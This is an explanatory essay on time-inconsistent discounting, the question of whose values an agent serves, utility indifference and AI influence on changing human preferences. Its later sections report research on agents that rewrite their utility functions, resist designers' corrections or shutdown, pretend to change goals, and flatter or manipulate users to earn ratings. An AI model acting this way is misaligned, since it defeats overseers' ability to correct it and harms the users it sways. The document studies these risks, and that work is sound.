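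There may be more than one equilibrium. In the stopping example, a player should wait if the next player will stop, and stop if the next player will wait. The policy can therefore stop at every odd step, for a reward of 1/2, or at every even step, for a reward of 2/3. Here the first player can choose the better equilibrium by waiting, but the players may not always agree on which is better. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports a more extreme case from economics, in which Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model with time-inconsistent discounting. Lattimore and Hutter consider this problem another reason to use consistent discounting.

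Designers can't always choose that, because the successive players may really be different people. As *Being serious about non-commitment* points out, a government's long-term plan depends on whoever is in office later.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation discounts the value of the next state by a single number, which gives the wrong answer with hyperbolic discounting. On day 30, the person values the $110 due on day 31 at 55. Multiplying 55 by 1/31, the weight for a delay of 30 days, gives about 1.77, but the person values the $110 at 3.44 on day 0. The action that looks best for day 30 also depends on the day from which the agent measures delays.

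Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate two properties of discounting. Let D(s, t) be the weight at time s of a reward at time t. The weights are multiplicative if

D(s, t) = D(s, u) D(u, t) for every time u between s and t,

and they are time-homogeneous if they depend only on the delay, t − s. Under mild conditions, only a constant discount rate has both properties. If the weights are multiplicative but depend on the date, a version of the Bellman equation still works, but the best policy may change over time. If they depend only on the delay and aren't multiplicative, the equation fails, and Ko and Huh look for an equilibrium rather than an optimal policy.

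### Learning with many discount factors

An early approach in deep reinforcement learning relied on the fact that hyperbolic weights are an average of ordinary ones. For k = 1,

1/(1 + t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ.

A few discount factors can approximate this average. With factors of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the average weights after delays of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.5 and 0.324, compared with exact values of 1, 0.5 and 0.333. Fedus and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action for many discount factors at once. Ordinary methods can learn the estimates for each factor, and a weighted sum of these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value. They also found that learning several sets of values often improved an agent's scores on Atari games, even without hyperbolic discounting.

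But this agent uses the same weighted sum at every step, so it restarts its discounting each time, like the naive person. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call the approach theoretically incoherent because the resulting policy may not be best for any single goal. They credit *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) with recognising that the policy has to depend on time.

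Their solution is to keep the weights from the start of the episode, as if the agent had committed itself then. If dₜ is the original weight of a reward at time t, the value of action a in state s is

Qₜ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) × (value of the best action at the next step),

averaged over the possible next states. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 after nine steps and 31/32 after thirty, so on day 30 the agent waits for the $110. The agent needs a clock, because the best action in the same state can differ between an early step and a late one.

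An agent with a set of discount factors multiplies each factor's weight by the factor itself at every step, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example with three factors, each starts with a third of the weight, but after five steps the factor of 5/6 has 93% of it.

Moghimi and colleagues compared this method with the one that restarts its discounting, using the same hyperbolic weights in 50 Atari games. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It kept a considerable advantage when the other agent could also see the time. They did only three training runs per game, each a fifth of the usual length. The comparison is evidence that pursuing one fixed goal helps an agent learn, but it doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is a better goal than ordinary discounting, because both agents used hyperbolic discounting.

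### Learning an equilibrium

Keeping the original weights makes sense if the designer wants the agent to carry out its first plan. If each later self should act on its own weights, the agent has to learn an equilibrium, and standard methods can fail. Policy iteration, for example, alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to any actions that look better. In the stopping example, each player would gain by stopping when they all wait, and by waiting when they all stop, so policy iteration can alternate between the two policies forever.

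*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) study policy iteration for time-inconsistent problems. Entropy regularisation gives the agent a bonus for choosing at random, which makes its policy change smoothly when the estimated values change. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) still calls progress on learning equilibria in continuous time very limited.

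Ko and Huh's program simulates many futures from the current moment instead of learning a value function. It discounts each reward by its delay, calculates how a small change in the state would affect the discounted total, and uses this to choose an action that balances the immediate reward against the effect on later states. Each decision uses discount weights measured from its own time, so the policy approximates an equilibrium. Ko and Huh report better accuracy and stability than methods based on Bellman-style equations. However, the program needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment that lets it calculate the effects of small changes.

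### People with different discount factors

Combining the preferences of several people can cause reversals even if each person is consistent. Suppose a household robot gives equal weight to two partners, one with a daily discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. A reward that they value equally has a combined weight of 1 today, (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 tomorrow, and (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 the day after. The first day of delay multiplies the weight by 0.7 and the second by about 0.76. This daily multiplier keeps rising towards 0.9 because the impatient partner gives almost no weight to the distant future.

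Suppose the robot can collect a reward of 100 tomorrow or 135 the day after. Today these are worth 70 and 71.6, so it plans to wait for the 135. Tomorrow they will be worth 100 and 94.5, so it will take the 100 instead.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows the same problem in one person with two aims. Each day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

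| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The person plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow they face the same choice and play again, so they end up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward on the original states can solve this problem in general. The theorem requires the combined preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, to be consistent over time, and to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone involved is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the robot's weights stay the same, its discount factor has to match both partners':

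1. Take two futures starting tomorrow that the patient partner considers equally good but the impatient one doesn't. The robot's preference between them comes entirely from the impatient partner.
2. For the impatient partner, the difference between these futures is half as large today as it will be tomorrow. The same must be true for the robot, so its discount factor is 0.5.
3. Two futures that differ only for the patient partner show in the same way that the robot's discount factor is 0.9.

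Pitis removes the contradiction by letting the weights change, multiplying each by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. Moghimi and colleagues adjust the weights of their discount factors in the same way. Giving everyone the same discount factor would also remove the contradiction, but it would override how much people actually care about the future.

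The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective. With fixed discount factors, it can calculate these numbers from the elapsed time. If the discount factors depend on states and actions, as in the cliff example, the numbers also depend on the agent's history.

The drawback is that the preferences of the first day decide everything. After ten days, the impatient partner has only about 0.3% of the weight, although they still care as much as ever about what happens that day. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes the adjusted weights with fresh ones at each step:

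new weight = η × (adjusted weight) + (1 − η) × (fresh weight).

The agent follows the first day's plan forever at η = 1, and chooses by each day's own preferences at η = 0. In one example, a person's taste shifts over ten days from constant play to occasional play. With η = 0, they play for five days and then one day in every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. With η = 1, they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. With η = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play one day in every ten. This plan respects the later taste and is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, about 3% less than the plan with η = 1.

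## Whether an agent should protect its present values or serve its later ones

Historical discounting balances a person's first plan against their later tastes, but it takes the change in taste as given. Some agents can cause or prevent changes in what they want. A program might rewrite its own utility function, and someone deciding whether to have a child may know that parents often come to want different things. Such an agent has to choose which of its possible utility functions to use in evaluating the decision.

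### The case for keeping present goals

Suppose an AI system wants only to make paperclips, and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would result, so it would almost always keep its present one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use this example in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* to explain why Omohundro expected self-improving systems to guard their utility functions.

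Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will act on next. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
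- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes it will go on choosing as it does now whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

In their example, a program plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, and that it will earn an average of 0.8 per move if it keeps its goal but only 0.1 if it stops caring how it plays. The three agents then value the future as follows:

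| Agent | Keeps its goal | Switches to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because doing so gives it a score of 1 at every step, the highest possible. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting high scores, and people may find it hard to stop the agent. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it might type it by accident or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent does not change its goal.

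Under the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in the situations it actually reaches. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent gives that observation some probability and counts the loss by its present utility function, so the new policy looks worse and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

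The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to receive rewards for games it hadn't won. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of agent training produces. Everitt and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning leads to hedonistic agents, but this worry may not apply to trained agents if Turner is right that they don't come to value reward itself.

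Whether an agent should keep its goal also depends on how good the goal is. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. If the designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it would have a reason to stop learning them. It might also remove its tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

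### Strategic reasons to change a goal

Unlike in the paperclip comparison, a system can do better by its present utility function if it changes that function, when other agents respond to what it wants. Suppose Alice's help is worth 10 to the system, which promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once Alice has helped, the system gains nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this and doesn't help, so the system gets 0. If the system adds a penalty of 5 for breaking promises to its utility function and lets Alice inspect its code, she can see that it will keep its promise, so she helps. By its old utility function, the system then gets 10 − 3 = 7.

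A system that can change its goal may serve the old goal better by doing so, because other agents can respond to the change. Miller and colleagues argue that the system must expect a better result as judged by its old utility function, and that this will usually happen only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. A system much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goal.

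Bargaining gives another example. Suppose two agents must divide $100, and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 can expect the other to settle for $20, but if both agents felt this way, they would get nothing. Similarly, an agent that hates giving in to blackmail is a poor target for it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies and makes itself hate green paperclips, so that the enemies will produce them out of spite.

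Becoming visibly honest can leave a system worse off. Suppose the system has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong and destroy it if he knows it is weak, for a loss to the system of 10. If he is unsure, he will raid the fields, for a loss of 2. If everyone knows that the system can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so its silence will reveal a weak one, and its average loss will be 5. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker will learn nothing from what it says and will always raid the fields, for a loss of 2.

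A series of such changes can defeat the original goal, even if each looks worthwhile at the time. In one of Miller and colleagues' stories, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker ally, and each adopts a goal that weights both products equally. They then meet a powerful system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips under their shared goal, so they agree, and the former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

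The agent could have prevented this by refusing, from the start, any later change that was bad for its original goal. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. Trust is hard to establish anyway, because a system would often do best by pretending to change, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores its old goal. Miller and colleagues describe these situations informally and don't estimate how often real systems would face them.

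### Why present values may have no special authority

In all of these strategic cases, the agent uses its old utility function to decide whether to make the change. Several philosophers have asked why the old function should be the standard.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

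The wife may well feel bound by her promise to the young man. But the older man could just as easily disown the younger one. The young man can bind the older one because he acts first, and acting first is not evidence that his values are better.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His old preferences count against the decision and his new ones in favour of it. In her view, such a decision changes the beliefs and desires the person would use to judge whether it was rational.

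Ullmann-Margalit discusses the suggestion of asking which preferences the person would prefer to have. This helps in some cases. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and who could change by spending time with a more light-hearted friend. But preferences about preferences can change too. The new father once wanted not to become like his friends, and later approved of having become like them. Pettigrew concludes that the suggestion only moves the problem to preferences about preferences.

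L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people may be unable to know in advance what they will value. She argues that nobody can know what having a first child is like without having one, and that the experience can change a parent's core preferences. A prospective parent therefore can't assign a utility to the outcome by imagining it. Paul suggests they ask instead how much they want to discover what the new life would be like.

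Pettigrew responds by treating a person's future utility as another uncertain fact. If 40% of parents who resemble the person value parenthood at 2 and the other 60% value it at 4, its expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports wouldn't be authentic, because the person can't imagine what the outcome would be like to experience. Her own proposal seems open to the same objection, because wanting to discover an experience doesn't involve imagining it either.

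### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes that people should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The utility of an outcome for the group would be the weighted average of the utilities these selves give it.

His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation would suit her well enough, while police work would frustrate her as she is now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police she would come to value conformity more and would enjoy the work. Her selves value the two careers as follows:

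| Career | Past self | Present self | Later self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose Aneri ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of α and her later self a weight of 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5. The two are equal when α = 5/7, or about 0.71. If α is 0.6, police work is worth 5.8 and she should join the police. If α is 0.8, it is worth 4.4 and she should choose conservation. If she instead weights all three selves equally, police work is worth about 5.3, still more than conservation at 5.

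Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, but suggests reasons for giving some selves more weight than others. One is that a past self may have made sacrifices from which the person now benefits. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to future selves that share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and experiences. He also gives more weight to selves whose values are similar to the present self's, so the police officer Aneri would become gets less.

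As a police officer, Aneri would value conservation at only 1, but the calculation doesn't use this number because it evaluates each career by the utility function she would have in that career. It therefore doesn't matter whether she would later prefer the career she chose to the alternative.

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why this is reasonable. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have the other. Suppose her later self would value either outcome at 10, while her present self values becoming pregnant now at 2 and waiting at 8. Her later utilities are equal, so the choice depends on her present ones, and she should wait.

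The right choice can even be one the person would wish they had made differently. Suppose one pill makes you love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream slightly more, while another makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet either way, but the first option is clearly better.

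### Objections to the weighted sum

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs rejects the problem Pettigrew is trying to solve. In decision theory, agents should maximise expected utility by their current utility function, and he sees no reason to make an exception when that function may change. If Aneri cares whether she will be content in ten years, her present utility of 3 for police work already reflects that concern, and adding her later self's utility of 10 counts it twice. This is a good reply for people who care about their later selves. But someone can resent the person they expect to become, and their present utilities then leave out that person's interests altogether.

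Pettigrew's proposal needs a common scale for Aneri's present and later utilities, which the axioms of expected utility don't provide. One standard way to compare people's utilities assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If the two careers were the only outcomes, Aneri's present self would give police work 0 and conservation 1. As a police officer she would reverse those numbers, and as a conservation officer she would keep them. With weight α on her present self, police work would be worth 1 − α and conservation 1, so she should choose conservation whenever α is above 0. Pettigrew accepts that he needs a common scale and discusses several ways to find one. Until people agree on a method, the threshold of 5/7 is only as reliable as the utilities used to calculate it.

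Under the weighted sum, people also have some of the hedonistic agent's incentive to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. If a pill would make someone assign a utility of 1,000 to staring at a wall, even a small weight on their later self could justify taking it. Pettigrew can answer by giving less weight to selves whose values are far from the present ones. He applies this rule to the case of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity but knows that after retiring he would rather leave the money to his children.

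Suppose signing is worth 10 to Fernando now and −20 to his retired self. If his present self gets a weight of 0.6 and his retired self 0.4, the total is −2 and he shouldn't sign. If the distance between their values shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 4 and he should. Pettigrew expects the retired self's weight to keep falling as his wishes become more extreme. But unless it falls fast enough, those wishes can still decide the outcome. If the loss grows to 100 and the retired self's weight only drops to 0.1, the total is −1 and Fernando shouldn't sign. The rule also measures distance from his present values, which gives them back much of the authority that the proposal was supposed to question.

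Weights that depend on closeness to the present self change as time passes, so they can cause the same kind of reversals as hyperbolic discounting. Fernando might pay to sign the agreement now and pay again at retirement to get out of it. Arif Ahmed has objected that this kind of discounting leaves people open to exploitation. Pettigrew answers that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational, and on this he disagrees with Gustafsson.

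Pettigrew also discusses an objection from Hild that the recommendation can depend on how finely a person describes the options. Adopting a child might look better than not adopting, but worse once the person distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one. The ranking can change because the broad description relies on each self's own estimate of the child's temperament, while the finer one relies on how much each self would value the temperament the child actually has. Pettigrew replies that the description should include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This gives a definite answer in principle, but few people could list everything they might ever care about.

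### Paying an agent to change its values

Designers who expect to correct an AI system's values don't want it to protect its present values or to steer itself towards ones it can satisfy easily. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates both dangers with a hypothetical agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and it can ask its programmers which.

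An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its present mixture of values. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which scores 0.5, or cause three deaths, which score 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each result by the values it would have after hearing the answer, the cake scores 1 and the deaths score 3. The average is 2, so it asks. But if it already expects the programmers to say "cake", asking scores only 1, which is less than the 1.5 for not asking, so it prefers not to find out.

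Armstrong's ideal agent could never expect to push its values in a known direction, whatever else it learns. A good Bayesian reasoner treats evidence this way, since anyone who knows they will soon be more confident of something should be more confident already. But he admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent, so he also proposes a more direct method, utility indifference.

The idea resembles compensation. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, an earlier post by Armstrong, a donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and considers a pound to Oxfam worth a tenth as much. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor loses nothing by switching the £10 to Oxfam. Designers can pay an artificial agent in utility instead of money. When its utility function changes from v to w, they add a constant:

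payment = E(v if it keeps v) − E(w if it changes to w),

where E is the agent's expectation just before the change. If it expects 10 by keeping v and 4 under w, the payment is 6. After the change it expects 4 + 6 = 10, exactly as before, so it has no reason to resist the change or to seek it. The constant doesn't affect its later choices, which depend only on w.

Armstrong's first formula subtracted the expected value of v after the change, instead of the expected value of w. This fails if w is v − 10. The agent would behave the same way under either function, so the payment would be 0, but its expected utility would fall from 10 to 0 and it would resist the change. The corrected formula gives a payment of 10, which makes up the loss. It also cancels any difference in scale. If multiplying w by 100 raised its expected value from 4 to 400, the payment would become −390 and the total would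 still be 10. Indifference therefore doesn't need the common scale that Pettigrew's weighted sum requires.

To calculate the compensatory reward, the agent has to consider what would happen if it kept v, even though the change is going to happen. Armstrong therefore sends the signal for the change through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent can then estimate what it would achieve if the signal were blocked. He first used this method to make a system indifferent to someone pressing its off switch.

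Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on the utility function v before the change and purely on w after it, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change. The proof requires that the utilities be bounded, or at least that the agent can achieve only bounded amounts of them. The agent is also indifferent between possible new utility functions, so it has no reason to influence which one it gets, as long as doing so wouldn't affect v.

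The same indifference makes the agent behave badly as the change approaches. Suppose it can gain 5 by v's standard now or 8 later, but will switch to w in the meantime. Because it plans as if the switch will fail, it waits for the 8 and then never collects it. It will also sacrifice anything it is about to value for a tiny gain by its current values. For example, it will reduce its expectation under w from 4 to 0 to raise its expectation under v from 10 to 10.01, because the reward compensating it for the switch will rise from 6 to 10.01. Armstrong regards this as a necessary, though possibly undesirable, consequence of indifference.

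The agent may have no reason to maintain the mechanism that changes its values, and it might build other agents without it. Armstrong credits *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper he wrote with Soares and others, with identifying these problems. The formula also does not determine when an agent's values should change or what they should become. If the designers choose bad criteria, the agent will adopt bad values without resisting.

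A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* worried that such an agent wouldn't resist a saboteur. Armstrong replied that it would be indifferent only to changes made through an approved process, such as certain conversations with certain people, and would resist any others. The commenter then asked how to define the process so that it excluded accidents, such as random noise overwriting the memory that stores v. The definition must be narrow enough to exclude sabotage but broad enough to include legitimate corrections, which the agent would otherwise resist.

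## Training agents for people whose preferences change

Armstrong's proposal lets designers decide in advance which changes to an agent's values count as legitimate. Nobody can decide this in advance for the people an AI system serves, and the system's own behaviour may change their values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Perhaps she has changed her mind. But an assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with her fast food, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

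### The dynamic reward MDP

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary MDP so that the person's reward function can change. A dynamic reward MDP consists of:

- states s and actions a, as before
- cognitive states θ that the person may be in, where θ covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ
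- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which give the chance of each next state and next cognitive state.

The transition probabilities for θ depend on the AI's action, so the AI can change the person as well as the world. Any of the reward functions can be used to score any step, even the reward function of a cognitive state the person isn't in at that step. If a single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should presumably follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

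The obstacle here is deciding which θ should score each step. Enlarging the state, which worked for the fruit eater, doesn't remove this obstacle, because a designer who adds θ to the state and writes one reward function that depends on it still has to make that decision. Once the designer has decided, an ordinary MDP whose state records the whole history can always express the decision.

### One trainer, three verdicts

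Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired (or makes her tired again). Tired and energised, she scores the trainer's actions differently:

| | Nudge | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
| Energised Diana | 100 | −100 |

When she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on occasions when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then. Suppose the trainer acts three times, starting when she is tired. The better policy depends on whose scores it adds up:

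| Who scores the steps | Always nudge | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If we score the trainer's actions by Diana's initial preferences, the trainer should leave her alone. If we score each action by her current preferences, the first nudge earns −100 and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, nudging earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H, so nudging is better if there are at least three steps. If we use her final preferences, nudging is better even if the trainer acts only once, because the nudge gives her the preferences we then use to score it.

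Many people would side with the energised Diana, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematical structure. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see them, but once converted he would always want to. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no rule that considers only the numbers can judge both cases correctly.

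One could reply that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different, such as the fact that Bob would come to believe falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact and turn it into rewards. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant, which can influence people in many more ways than its designers can foresee.

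### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the scores and test them on Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

| Objective | What scores each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
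|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's first reward function | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Final reward | The person's last reward function | Influence | Encourage until the last step |
| Privileged reward | One function that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Real-time reward | The person's function at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The same, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing | Encourage |
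| Natural shifts reward | The function they would have had by then without the AI | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but the AI must not alter how the person develops | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every function the person could have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The table covers the case where Diana starts tired, Bob starts without an interest in conspiracy theories, and the AI acts at least three times.

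An agent trained on initial reward can still have a reason to influence people, even though their later preferences don't count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward function regularly may not help, since Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories after being shown them. Optimizing initial reward can also lead a person to lose the preferences that the reward is based on. To satisfy Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him writing, although he then scores every step at −10.

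Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to the person's earlier preferences, so the AI can do anything to them as long as they end up approving. Privileged reward avoids this problem if the designer picks the right function, perhaps the one the person would have if they were better informed and unbiased. But to pick it, the designer has to settle the moral question that the objective was meant to resolve. A fixed function can also lead the AI to change the person who holds it, as Derek's ambition does.

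Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, but this rewards the AI for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible reward functions in a deterministic environment, where the change from one to the other can't be undone. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain grows with the horizon.

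Another of their examples doesn't even need a disagreement between the two selves:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves would rather the AI never influenced them. Over three steps, the AI earns 15 by doing nothing, but 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing them twice and then stopping. The changed self's scores are the original self's plus 20, so over a fixed number of steps the two have the same preferences. The AI's incentive to influence them comes only from comparing their scores on a common scale, which the axioms of expected utility don't provide. Bob could try to protect himself by scoring conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, but the converted Bob could exaggerate in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

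Myopic reward removes the incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets an immediate click and only later makes users distrust the recommendations. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored using one. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for encouraging addiction, which takes time to develop.

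It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender seems myopic if it picks one video at a time by predicting the user's total viewing time for the session. But if engineers keep retraining its predictions on the results of its latest choices, the process amounts to policy iteration. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender eventually learns the best policy for the whole session.

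Natural shifts reward judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer, so the trainer does nothing. The assistant still pushes Derek into a life he will hate, because he would have kept his ambition without it. Constrained real-time reward protects Derek by forbidding the AI from changing how a person's preferences would naturally develop. But this also prevents a tutor from getting a student interested in mathematics, and in most of the examples the only policy allowed is to do nothing.

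Both objectives depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing, which isn't always well defined. For example, a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, keeps only the policies that every reachable reward function scores at least as high as doing nothing. It then drops any policy if another is better by one of these functions and no worse by the rest. The AI may still change people, but only in ways that all their possible selves accept. Suppose Diana's trainer could also play quiet music, which leaves her tired and is worth 12 to the tired Diana and −50 to the energised one. The trainer could play the music, because both scores are higher than those for doing nothing, but it could never nudge her, because a single nudge lowers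 the tired Diana's total.

This lets every self the AI could bring about veto an action, including the conspiracy theorist Bob would become only if the AI manipulated him. Giving the AI a new way to manipulate someone can then make a harmless action unacceptable, because the self that manipulation would create might object to it. When no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

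### Where training brings in the incentive

Most training methods treat a person's reward function as fixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits one hidden reward function to people's comparisons, usually by assuming that the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as the most common model of human preferences in the field. The fitted function has to account for every answer, regardless of when the person gave it or what they had just read.

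When people do change, the timing of the feedback determines which of their selves the AI serves. Carroll and colleagues match common methods to the objectives above:

- A recommender trained on clicks gets each reward from the user as they are at that moment, so it pursues something like real-time reward.
- A developer might learn a user's reward function once and then train a chatbot on it over long simulated conversations, which resembles initial reward. If the user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot will learn to encourage them.
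- In standard RLHF for language models, people compare responses after reading them. This resembles final reward, because the response can affect the person before they judge it. Flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts can all earn a better rating.

If flattering answers get higher ratings, training makes them more common, even if the system has no plan to manipulate anyone and doesn't represent the user's feelings.

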